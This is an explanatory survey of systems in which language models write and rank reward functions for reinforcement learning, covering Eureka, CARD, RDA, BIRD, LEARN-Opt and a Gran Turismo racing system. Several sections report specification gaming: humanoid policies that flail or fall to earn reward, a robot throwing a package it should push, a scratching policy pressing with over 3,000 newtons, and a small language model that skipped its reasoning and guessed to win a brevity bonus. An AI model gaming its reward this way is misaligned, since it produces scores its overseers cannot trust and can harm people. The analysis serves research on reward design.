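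In crowds with randomised pedestrians, EvoNav's robot reached its goal in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 91.4% for CARD and 86.7% for Eureka. The later stages contributed to that result, so it doesn't show how much the ranking stage helped. EvoNav assumes that a reward that ranks old trajectories well will also train a good policy. It relies on this assumption more than CARD does, because it evolves generations of rewards to fit one fixed set of trajectories.

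### Removing near-duplicates

When a language model writes 16 rewards from the same prompt, many of them will be alike. To avoid training on the same idea twice, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the text of the rewards. It also compares their meaning with a language-embedding model, since two pieces of code can use different names for the same calculation. It groups rewards with a similarity above 0.95, picks one at random from each group for training, and discards the rest.

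The "uncertainty" in the name is a score for each reward component:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\text{number of close matches}}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of rewards in the batch. A component with close matches in 12 of 16 rewards scores 0.25, and one with no match scores 1. The reasoning is that a model repeats itself when it knows a task well and varies its answers when it doesn't.

A high score doesn't disqualify a reward. Yang and colleagues found that components scoring above 0.9 were often ones that human designers had not used, and that removing them made the resulting policies worse. Their system therefore gives unusual rewards extra training runs to try different weights. It drops only redundant rewards, which may still be good.

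The search reached similar success rates with clearly fewer training runs when it used the filter. The full system used about half as many runs as Eureka, but this is weaker evidence for the filter because the two systems also tune weights differently.

The weight tuning also makes the filter safer. Changing the lifting weight in the cube example from 30 to 1 could ruin the reward, but the two versions would differ by only a couple of characters. Yang and colleagues can discard one of them because a separate optimiser adjusts the weights of the one they keep. Eureka has no such optimiser, so the same filter could throw away its best candidate. A reversed sign is an even smaller change in the text, and adjusting positive weights would not repair it.

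Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in their racing rewards. After they adjusted the weights to match their best reward as closely as possible, the other rewards' correlation with it averaged nearly 1. They suggested that tuning the weights better could produce good agents more consistently.

### A check that rejected nothing

BIRD used expert demonstrations to check candidate rewards on four Meta-World tasks: picking and placing an object, pushing one, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. Meta-World includes scripted policies that can do these tasks. Before training, a program confirmed that each candidate gave the scripted expert a higher reward than a random policy.

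The check rejected none of the roughly 600 candidates. Claude Opus 5 had written them all, and the check was easy to pass. A scripted expert moves its gripper to the object and a random policy usually doesn't, so almost any sensible reward term for approaching the object would separate the two. Passing is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward trains. Training results can vary widely even within one batch, as they did in the button-press round.

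Removing the check had no clear effect on the results. In one pair of otherwise matching configurations, average task success was 0.01 below RDA's with or without the check. In another comparison, removing it reduced the advantage over RDA from 0.13 to 0.01, although the confidence intervals overlap. The check had never stopped a bad reward, so bad rewards getting through cannot explain that drop. The drop may be chance, or it may have happened because removing the check also meant that the video judge and the model writing the code no longer saw the demonstrations' rewards.

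### When screening can pay

A check saves training time only if it rejects candidates that would otherwise have been trained. Execution checks easily find such candidates when the model's code often crashes. Quality checks have more difficulty finding them, because a model that writes working code usually also gets the basics right, such as rewarding the gripper for approaching the object.

The value of a filter also depends on how long training takes. Training a policy took 30 minutes on the Meta-World tasks that Sun and colleagues used, and up to about four hours on their other tasks. Training a full Gran Turismo agent takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search used runs a fifth of that length, but skipping five candidates would still save about ten days of machine time per round, so even a modestly accurate filter would be worth having.

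A filter that keeps a fixed number of candidates is also fairly safe. Even if the alignment coefficient is pure noise, training on five of ten drafted rewards is no worse than drafting five and training on all of them, except that it requires five more drafts. A pass mark like CARD's can do more harm, because a faulty trajectory could make it reject one good reward after another.

The stored trajectories have to include informative failures. A trajectory in which an arm grips the cube but never lifts it is useful because a badly weighted reward may score it highly. Random flailing is much less useful. The best trajectories therefore come from policies that partly work, which a search won't have until it has done some training.

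### Why a good ranking is not enough

A reward that ranks old trajectories perfectly may still not produce a good policy. The clearest example is the sparse reward for lifting the cube. It gives every successful lift more than every failure, so it passes CARD's test and can have an alignment coefficient of 1, but an agent trained on it learns almost nothing.

The opposite problem occurs when an agent learns quickly and finds behaviour missing from the stored trajectories. Suppose the store contains only proper lifts and attempts in which the cube never left the table. A reward for the cube's height would rank these correctly. During training, the agent might then discover that it can also earn reward by flicking the cube into the air, a flaw the check would not have revealed.

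CARD's test can also pass a reward that favours failure, because it compares average rewards per step while the agent maximises the total. Suppose a successful attempt ends after 100 steps with an average reward of 0.6, and a failed one runs for 200 steps with an average of 0.5. The reward passes the test, but the totals are 60 for succeeding and 100 for failing. With a discount factor of 0.99 they are about 38 and 43, so the agent still does better by not finishing the task.

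Similarity to a human-written reward has also been a poor predictor of performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that would not change the optimal policy. This distance had almost no correlation with the task score (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo). The comparison left out the weakest candidates, and including them might have produced a stronger relationship. The Gran Turismo comparison included every reward that the system trained on, but a candidate's correlation with the expert-designed reward was still only weakly related to its agent's finishing position.

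None of these checks fully accounts for the learner. When Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor, the ranking of their reward tables changed almost completely, but each table's alignment coefficient would have stayed the same.

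## The task score that ranks candidates

Checks before training can throw out a broken reward, but most systems choose between the remaining ones by training a policy on each and measuring it with the task score $F$. Nobody has to write a reward for such a search, but somebody has to write $F$. For Eureka, the designers of the benchmarks had already done that, and Ma and colleagues used their scores in five places:

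1. In each round, the candidate whose policy has the highest $F$ becomes the parent of the next batch.
2. The report to the language model shows how $F$ changed during the winner's training run.
3. Each policy counts at its best checkpoint, meaning the saved version with the highest $F$.
4. The search returns the reward with the highest $F$ from any round, and only the best of five searches goes forward.
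5. The published comparison with human-written rewards uses $F$ again.

A mistake in $F$ would affect all five. Suppose a walking robot's score measured only how far its head had moved. A tall robot that fell forwards would score well, the search would refine rewards for falling, and falling would appear as a success in the published results.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested some of these uses in a larger experiment that switched on 30 design choices separately across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, including ranking candidates by task success. Scoring a policy by its highest $F$ during training made no clear difference. Choosing the checkpoint where the policy scored highest on its own candidate reward did help, and this doesn't require $F$.

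### What the scores measure

The first six scores below come from the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, and the last three from BIRD. Distances are in the simulators' own units.

| Task | Task score |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | How long the pole stays up |
| Hover near a point | Minus the distance to the point |
| Run (humanoid) | Distance gained per step |
| Open a drawer | 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39, otherwise 0 |
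| Throw an object from one hand to the other | 1 if the object is within 0.03 of its target, otherwise 0 |
| Push two blocks to two goals | 1 if both blocks are within 0.1 of their goals, 0.5 if only the left one is, otherwise 0 |
| Press a button (Meta-World) | Share of attempts with success on at least one step |
| Scratch an itch (Assistax) | Share of steps with the tool on its target and a contact-force condition met |
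| Walk (HumanoidBench) | Mean forward speed as a share of 1 m/s, up to a maximum of 1 |

These definitions are short, but each involves design choices. Meta-World requires only one successful step, so an arm that inserts a peg and then knocks it out again still succeeds. Assistax instead counts the time on target. The block-pushing score gives half credit for the left block alone and none for the right block alone, which looks like an oversight.

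### Why not train on the score itself?

Training directly on $F$ would avoid the search, but it worked poorly in *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), which tested it on ten of the two-handed manipulation tasks from the benchmark that Eureka used. Policies trained on the success condition alone succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. The best result was 6%, on closing a door, and five tasks had a success rate of zero. With the same training settings, policies trained on rewards from six search methods had average success rates between 64% and 92%, depending on the method.

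| Reward | Average success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Success condition alone | 0.014 |
| R\* | 0.640 |
| REvolve | 0.655 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 |
| Eureka | 0.792 |
| ARBO, the system of Li and colleagues | 0.918 |

The reason is the exploration problem from the cube example: a pair of untrained robot hands practically never throws and catches an object.

The comparison is slightly unfair to training directly on the success condition, because that is a single reward, while each score from the search is the best of up to 128 candidates and so partly reflects luck. But luck can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

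A success condition can also be so sparse that every candidate scores zero, and $F$ then provides no basis for choosing a parent. R\*'s best candidate scored zero on a task in which two hands side by side pass an object between them.

The objection is stronger when $F$ gives useful feedback at every step. Ma and colleagues call training on $F$ their "Sparse" baseline, but the humanoid's $F$ is not sparse, because it is the distance gained on each step. Booth and colleagues found that, with two common algorithms, the task score was the best of the rewards they tested, though their task was much simpler than running. A designer with a score like this should try training on it before running a search.

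Some scores can be computed only after an episode ends. In one task that Li and colleagues used, the agent operates a simulated power grid for four weeks in five-minute steps, 8,064 in all. The score depends on the total cost over the four weeks, including the cost of any blackout. An agent that received this score only at the end would have great difficulty working out which of its decisions had mattered.

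### Writing the score can be hard too

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) argue in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka moves the human effort from writing the reward to defining $F$, which can also be difficult. In their own system, LEARN-Opt, a language model writes the score. To run Eureka for comparison, they had to write scores by hand for five of Eureka's tasks, and some of these differ from the scores that Ma and colleagues used.

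For the pole on a cart, Ma and colleagues measured how long the pole stayed up, while Cardenoso and Caarls measured the average squared angle between the pole and the vertical. A cart that lets the pole swing widely but never drops it would get a perfect score on the first measure and a poor score on the second. For the drawer, Cardenoso and Caarls counted the share of steps on which it was open by at least 0.35, so a drawer held at 0.37 counts as open under their score but not under the 0.39 rule.

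In the later release of Eureka for the IsaacLab simulator, the running robots' $F$ uses a variable called `potentials`, which is missing from the observations given to the language model. To replace it with average forward speed, Cardenoso and Caarls had to call internal functions of the simulator. Someone working with a real robot would need another way to measure speed.

The power-grid score shows how elaborate $F$ can become. It adds up energy losses and the cost of corrections at every step. After a blackout, every remaining step costs as much as all the electricity customers have lost. A formula then converts the total to a scale on which an immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, a safe finish scores 80 and an idealised operator scores 100. The formula needs four reference costs for each of the 16 scenarios. Li and colleagues could take the whole scoring system from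 a competition, but somebody starting with a new grid would have to build one.

Like a reward, a score also needs protection against loopholes. Li and colleagues scored walking robots by their error in tracking a commanded speed. A robot could avoid most of that error by falling over at once, which ends the episode. The score therefore adds a penalty for every step lost to a fall.

Still, $F$ is usually easier to write than a reward, because it only has to detect success, while a reward has to guide an untrained agent to it. One comparison is enough to tell whether a drawer is open, while Eureka's reward for the same task needed three terms. This advantage shrinks when people care about how a robot does the task. For example, no obvious formula exists for a natural gait. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want, or may not exist.

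### Selecting and reporting on the same measure

When a ranking is noisy, the top candidate's score tends to be partly luck, so publishing that same score tends to overstate how good the candidate is. Retraining with new seeds or testing on new data removes most of this overstatement. Neither helps if $F$ is defined wrongly, because the new measurement repeats the error.

Cardenoso and Caarls measured the effect of reusing a seed. One version of LEARN-Opt ranks candidates by the hand-written scores, as Eureka does, and uses the same seed for every training run in the search. They ran ten searches per task with this version and trained a policy on each final reward with the search's seed, then with four new ones. The table shows the averages over the ten searches and the result for the simulator's own reward.

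| Measure | Search's own seed | Four new seeds | Simulator's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 8.12 | 7.01 | 7.04 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.33 | 4.53 | 5.79 |
| Drawer, share of steps open | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The average searched reward beat the simulator's reward on three of the four tasks with the search's own seed, but on none with new seeds. The drawer results vary so much between runs that they are weak evidence, but the quadcopter and both running robots also did worse with new seeds.

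Eureka did not show the same pattern in this experiment. Its average for the ant rose slightly with new seeds, from 5.28 to 5.55, and Cardenoso and Caarls call the difference between the systems surprising. They also point out that the other system's drop may not matter to somebody who only wants a working robot and can keep the policy from the lucky seed. Cardenoso and Caarls tested that policy from 128 random starting positions. The drop does matter to anyone who wants to reuse the reward or claim that one search method writes better rewards than another.

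Researchers differ in how well they guard against this. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward. Li and colleagues also trained their winning rewards with five new seeds and plotted the training curves, but the success rates in the table above come from the search's own seed. They call the 16 power-grid test scenarios "held-out" because the policies don't train on them, but the search ranks its candidates on the same scenarios that produce the reported score.

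Except on Meta-World, BIRD ranks its supervised methods' candidates by the reference reward and reports results using a different measure, such as forward speed. Both measures still come from the people who built the benchmarks or BIRD.

### A search that ranked rewards on the test set

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) applied the loop to a language model instead of a robot. The goal was to find rewards that would train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, to solve the school-level word problems in the GSM8K dataset. A larger model, Kimi K2, wrote ten rewards in each of five rounds. Each 500-step training run combined one candidate with three fixed rewards, two for formatting the answer properly and one for getting it right. The training algorithm sampled four answers to each question and reinforced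 the ones with above-average reward.

The search ranked candidates by a score called F1 on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. F1 combines two error rates. Ahmadi and colleagues counted wrong answers as one kind of error and missing answers as the other. Every question is then correct, wrong or missing, so the formula simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{missing}} = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

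where $a$ is the share of all questions answered correctly. F1 rises whenever $a$ does, so ranking by F1 gives exactly the same order as ranking by accuracy.

| Rewards used in training | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed rewards only | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Fixed rewards plus the best candidate | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| Fixed rewards plus five, one from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% |
| Fixed rewards plus five drawn at random | 0.047 | 2.4% |

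Ahmadi and colleagues used the same 1,319 test questions to rank the candidates and to measure the final results. The ranked list went into Kimi K2's next prompt and determined which rewards went into most of the combinations. Researchers normally keep a test set out of such decisions. Ahmadi and colleagues could have set aside part of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions for the ranking, with almost no extra work.

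This probably doesn't explain the main result. If all 50 candidates had been equally good, luck with the choice of questions would have raised the best one's accuracy by roughly 3 percentage points, and the reported gain is 22. Training twice more with the best combination gave 65.2% and 62.7%, so the gain also holds with different seeds. Luck could explain smaller differences, such as the one between the winner and the runner-up, which scored 65.1%, less than a point behind. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the two combinations as equivalent. They leave tests on other mathematics benchmarks to future work, so it is unknown whether the rewards help with anything except GSM8K.

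The definition of a correct answer also affected the ranking. The score counts an answer only if it is inside the right tags. The combination of the three best candidates scored 58.5%, clearly worse than the larger combinations, but the model had put many of its correct answers outside the tags. When Ahmadi and colleagues also accepted numbers elsewhere in the output, this combination's score rose to 67.7%, slightly above the winning combination's 67.3%.

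Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the gain to the ranked feedback because five rewards drawn at random did so badly. This argument is weak because the draw happened to include a reward that had already ruined training by itself. That reward gave a large bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and the model learned to skip the reasoning and write an almost arbitrary number. Two other candidates in the pool were nearly as destructive. About 72% of random draws would have missed all three, and nobody tested such a draw. The control shows that one terrible reward can spoil a combination, which is a good reason to measure candidates but weak evidence that the feedback caused the gain. The average F1 of new candidates did rise over the five rounds, from 0.596 to 0.632, but that is a much smaller change.

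One of the other two destructive rewards shows why a search needs $F$. It penalised the model for writing the correct answer anywhere in its reasoning, to stop it from copying the answer. The model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guessed, with an accuracy of 5.5%. The reward had a sensible purpose and its code ran without errors, so only the score showed the problem.

People supplied the correct answer to every question in this search. The search used those answers both in the fixed reward for correctness and to rank candidates. It therefore supplemented direct training on the task score.

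### Do high scores mean good behaviour?

Ranking candidates by $F$ assumes that a policy with a high $F$ does what people wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked this with a small human study. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated each from one to five on whether the robot did the task (completion). For 214 of the clips, they also rated whether it did the task in the way they expected (naturalness). They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. Most clips had only one rater. Where both rated the same clips, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips).

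The table compares the completion ratings with the score of the same filmed attempt, with both converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Meta-World, the score mostly matched the raters' judgments. The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are lower but very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76.

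A low correlation doesn't show whether the score or the rater was wrong, and the averages suggest different answers for the two benchmarks. On Assistax, the raters' average was higher than the average score. They could see the arm reach the patient, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place, so the score may well be the better guide. On HumanoidBench, the raters' average was much lower than the average score, which was the benchmark's reference reward divided by the total that counts as success. For walking, that reward is based on an upright posture, a speed close to 1 m/s and low effort, none of which requires the robot to put one foot in front of the other.

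Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of that total, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The clips show robots flailing forwards. A search ranking candidates by this reward could therefore finish with a high score and still not have a robot that walks properly. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on this benchmark, 70 were the lowest possible, so the result doesn't mean that higher scores made the movement worse.

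The flailing could have been a quirk of reinforcement learning, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned a reward comparable to that of the nine trained policies.

The study can show that high scores and bad behaviour occur together, because that takes only a few clear examples. The hand-written policies are especially useful examples because anyone can run them and check the reward. With only two raters, both authors, the study can't establish how often the two occur together, and it is too small to rank the search methods by naturalness. The researchers also chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the proportions don't describe what a typical search produces.

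The most worrying example, which doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, is a policy for scratching an itch. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, which includes terms for contact force, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

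## Replacing the task score with model judgments

Some tasks have no task score, so a search needs another way to rank its trained policies. Several systems use a language model or a vision-language model for this. The model may write a metric, rate recordings of each policy, or compare policies in pairs.

### Letting a model write the metric

In LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls have a language model write the score from two short texts that the user supplies. One states the objective, such as making a four-legged robot run forward as fast as possible. The other describes the system, explaining what each number in the observations and actions means, how episodes start, and when they end. The model never receives the environment's source code.

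The search starts like Eureka's, by training one policy on each of eight candidate rewards. A program then runs the trained policies and stores their observations and actions in a table with named columns. Given a planning prompt, the model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. Given a coding prompt, it turns the metric into a Python function, which the program tests on some of the stored data. With another prompt, the model writes a function to sort the candidates, because higher values are better for some metrics, such as speed, but worse for others, such as distance from the target.

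Cardenoso and Caarls call the resulting code an analyser. The model writes three analysers, each selects the candidate it ranks highest, and a majority vote determines the winner. The search reuses these three analysers for all later batches, so ranking them takes very little computation.

Voting helps if the analysers make different mistakes. Suppose each one picks the best candidate 70% of the time, independently of the others. At least two of them then pick it with probability

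$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The real gain is probably smaller, because the same model writes all three from the same description and may misread it the same way each time.

To choose the number of analysers, Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the vote agreed with their own hand-written metrics on 150 stored batches. Agreement improved up to three analysers and then levelled off. It fell when each analyser used more than one metric, probably because the extra metrics measured side issues, such as smooth movement, that the hand-written metrics ignored.

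In the main experiment, LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Eureka ranked its candidates by the same hand-written metrics that determined the final results. The table gives results with four new seeds.

| Measure | Simulator's own reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
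| Pole, squared angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Drawer, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Without access to the metrics, LEARN-Opt did about as well as Eureka. Its average was better on two tasks, and its best result was better on three. Its clearest win, on the drawer task, provides little evidence about ranking, because Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure there to source code that didn't match the task description.

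On average, both systems did worse than the simulator's own reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run several searches and keep the best result. But they used the hand-written metrics to pick the best of ten, and a user of LEARN-Opt isn't supposed to need those metrics. The model-written analysers could perhaps also choose between finished searches, but Cardenoso and Caarls didn't test this. For someone without a metric, the averages are a safer guide to expected performance than the best results.

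The version of LEARN-Opt that ranks by the hand-written metrics was more reliable on two tasks. The quadcopter's average distance from its goal fell from 0.75 to 0.46, and the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, with far less variation between searches. Results for the humanoid and the drawer hardly changed. Results for the pole got worse, from 5.59 to 6.88, but those ten results varied widely.

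These tasks are also fairly easy to measure. The description of the pole task defines upright as "when the pole angle is zero", which nearly states the hand-written metric. The experiment shows that a small model can often turn a clear description into a usable measure, but not how it would handle an objective that is harder to measure, such as a natural gait.

### Scoring recordings against a list of subtasks

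A number such as distance to the goal can't distinguish different ways of reaching it. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a humanoid that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka found a reward that made the robot throw the package instead. The benchmark counts that as a success because the package ends up in the right place.

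The RDA system gives a vision-language model the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene, and asks it to list about five to ten subtasks. For the package-pushing task, the model listed seven: stand upright, get behind the package, put both hands on it, face the destination, push, keep the push smooth, and stop within 10 cm of the target. The model then writes reward functions with components for these subtasks, and RDA trains a policy on each function.

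The system records three attempts by each policy. The video judge, GPT-5 in these experiments, receives 20 frames from an attempt and gives every subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, with a reason. A candidate's score is the average over its $K$ attempts and $J$ subtasks:

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{k,j}$$

The candidate with the highest average becomes the parent of the next round. In one attempt at the package task, the robot leaned on the box with its upper body and pushed it close to the target, but not close enough to succeed. The seven scores were 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.64. Reaching the target makes up only a seventh of the score, so a policy that fails the task can rank above one that succeeds if it moves less clumsily.

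Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They measured success with the benchmarks' checks. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each video followed the instruction, and called the result the alignment rate.

| Tasks | Method | Alignment rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
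| Tabletop | Benchmark's own reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Benchmark's own reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, RDA and Eureka performed similarly, although only RDA learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions much better but succeeded slightly less often. In the package task, an early RDA policy delivered the package every time but had an alignment rate of only 0.30 because it pushed the package with its torso. Later revisions raised the rate to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

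The alignment rate is itself a model's rating of a video. Lee and colleagues used a different model from the one in the search to limit bias, but both models come from the same company and may well make the same errors. The scale is also unclear. They say they divided ratings of one to five by five, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

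The success rates don't have this problem, but RDA achieved them with information about the benchmark's success condition. The environment code given to the model includes that condition, and the prompt for writing rewards asks for a large bonus when the agent meets it. The judge then receives the value of every reward component along with the frames, so it could often tell whether an attempt had met the benchmark's definition of success, even though nobody gave RDA a ranking of policies. In the charger task, its explanation for a score of 0 was that the success bonus had stayed at zero throughout.

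An ablation on the charger and package tasks added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time. Starting each training run from the best earlier policy raised the alignment rate from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis of recordings raised it to 0.82 and increased success from 0.55 to 0.83. This second addition changed both the ranking and the feedback for the next rewrite, so the ablation doesn't show which mattered more.

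### Comparing two agents at a time

A judge that compares two agents only has to pick which one did better, so it doesn't need to keep a consistent standard from one video to the next, as it would for absolute ratings. The Gran Turismo system uses comparisons because good sportsmanship has no obvious formula.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues compare a round's five agents in all ten pairs. They split the first lap, or the first three minutes if the lap takes longer, into 15-second stretches. For each stretch, GPT-4.1 receives a clip of both agents at ten frames per second, along with game data such as speed and position, and describes how the agents differ. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names a winner, without the option of a tie.

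A Bradley-Terry model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking. It assigns each agent a positive strength $p$ and assumes that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An agent with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. At the solution, each agent's number of wins $w_i$ equals the number that the model expects:

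$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If every pair meets exactly once, as in Gran Turismo, this equation ranks agents by their number of wins. An agent that wins all its comparisons has no finite strength, but it still ranks first. The model matters more when some pairs meet more often than others, because a win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one.

Comparing every pair also makes the ranking fairly tolerant of the judge's mistakes. If the judge picks the better agent in 74% of comparisons, the best of the five agents wins about three of its four comparisons on average, while the others average 1.8 wins.

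The judge agreed with people roughly 74% of the time. Ten people who knew the game watched videos of 100 pairs of agents and chose the better agent in each pair, with at least two people judging every pair.

| Source of the preference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Other people | 78.5% |
| Model with game data and video | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

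Random guesses would agree with people half the time. With only 100 pairs, the difference between the top two model versions could easily be due to chance, so the video may have added little. Removing the game data lowered agreement by 11 percentage points. The people also saw only videos, but they agreed with each other much more often than the video-only model agreed with them.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues then compared the final agents with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward function over a long period. Each agent started four-lap races in last place against 19 cars driven by the game. An agent counted as finishing last if its time touching other cars or its time off the track exceeded the worst figure from five GT Sophy agents. The researchers ran ten searches with each version of their system.

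| Version | Within the limits | Better average placing than GT Sophy | Best agent's distance to the first car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, no judge | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system with model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Expert human player | – | – | 549 m |

The first two versions also received written comments from a person after each round. In the third, a language model wrote the comments.

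If the judge chose at random, the full system would be roughly equivalent to training one reward per round, so the gap between the first two rows gives an idea of what selection contributed. The full system did better, but three successes against one in ten searches is weak evidence, and the full system also trained five times as many agents during the search.

Only the third version ran without a person. It used the same kind of judge to choose agents. One of its ten searches produced an agent that beat GT Sophy, but seven produced agents that broke the limits, even though the judge made good choices within each round.

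The evaluation also shows that people could write down a fair substitute for sportsmanship, namely finishing place with limits on contact and time off the track. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues withheld this measure from the search to test what the system could do without it. They also used the system without any such measure to train agents to race in reverse or drift as much as possible, and in each case one search was enough to satisfy human viewers.

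### The same search with and without a score

RDA and Eureka differ in too many ways to show how much is lost when a model's judgment replaces a task score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closer to measuring this loss with two new recipes in BIRD. ERA-U ranks candidates by the video judge's rating. ERA-S is the same program with one setting changed to rank them by the benchmark's reference reward, or by the success flag on Meta-World. In both recipes, the feedback to the model that writes the rewards still includes a report on each subtask.

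The researchers found ERA-U by hill-climbing: they started from RDA, changed one design choice or a small group of related choices at a time, and built on the changes that looked promising. They tried 24 configurations on the four Meta-World tasks that the published methods hadn't mastered. ERA-U, the last of them, adds five things to RDA:

- The model describes the idea behind a reward before writing the code.
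- Each policy counts at the checkpoint where it collected the most of its own candidate reward.
- The judge can give any score between 0 and 1.
- The judge receives numbers from the simulator's state as well as frames.
- A new reward replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

ERA-U beat RDA by 0.21 in average task success on these four tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.32. An earlier configuration, with the written idea but without the checkpoint rule, beat it by 0.01. The final step added the rule, turned off early stopping and raised the budget to 40 policy trainings. None of those changes involved the judge, so better judging may account for little of the gain.

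The searches in this process ranked rewards without the benchmark's score, but the researchers used that score to compare the 24 configurations. ERA-U can therefore run without a task score, but developing it this way required one. Testing on other tasks checks whether the recipe works beyond the four on which it was tuned. ERA-S was not tuned separately.

Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out the four tuning tasks, and when they left out all seven tasks they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, the strongest published supervised method, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. The paper also places ERA-U above every published supervised method except REvolve. ERA-U has a higher rating than REvolve, so the paper presumably makes this exception because the two were too close to separate.

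This ranking also comes from a Bradley-Terry model. Within each task, every search by one method is compared with every search by another, and the one with the higher benchmark score wins. The ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much, so a lead of 0.01 on a task counts the same as a lead of 0.5.

The results for individual tasks are less one-sided. On one of the 21 tasks, every method reached the maximum. Of the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, and they tied on one. Published methods led on the remaining seven, two of which were led by RDA.

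The relevant comparison for the video judge is between ERA-U and ERA-S, and ERA-S did better using the benchmark's signal. ERA-U's lead over Eureka isn't evidence that the judge ranks policies better than a task score, because ERA-U also has the checkpoint rule and starts each policy from the best earlier one, while Eureka does neither. ERA-U does show that other parts of a search can make up for some loss of accuracy in its ranking.

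### What the judges miss

A video judge can't rate behavior that its frames don't show. In BIRD, the judge receives 20 frames per attempt. Attempts on Assistax and HumanoidBench last 1,000 steps, so there is one frame for every 50 steps. A tool can press much too hard and ease off between two frames, and even a frame taken at the right moment shows the contact but not the force. To judge speed, the model has to infer how far the robot moved between frames.

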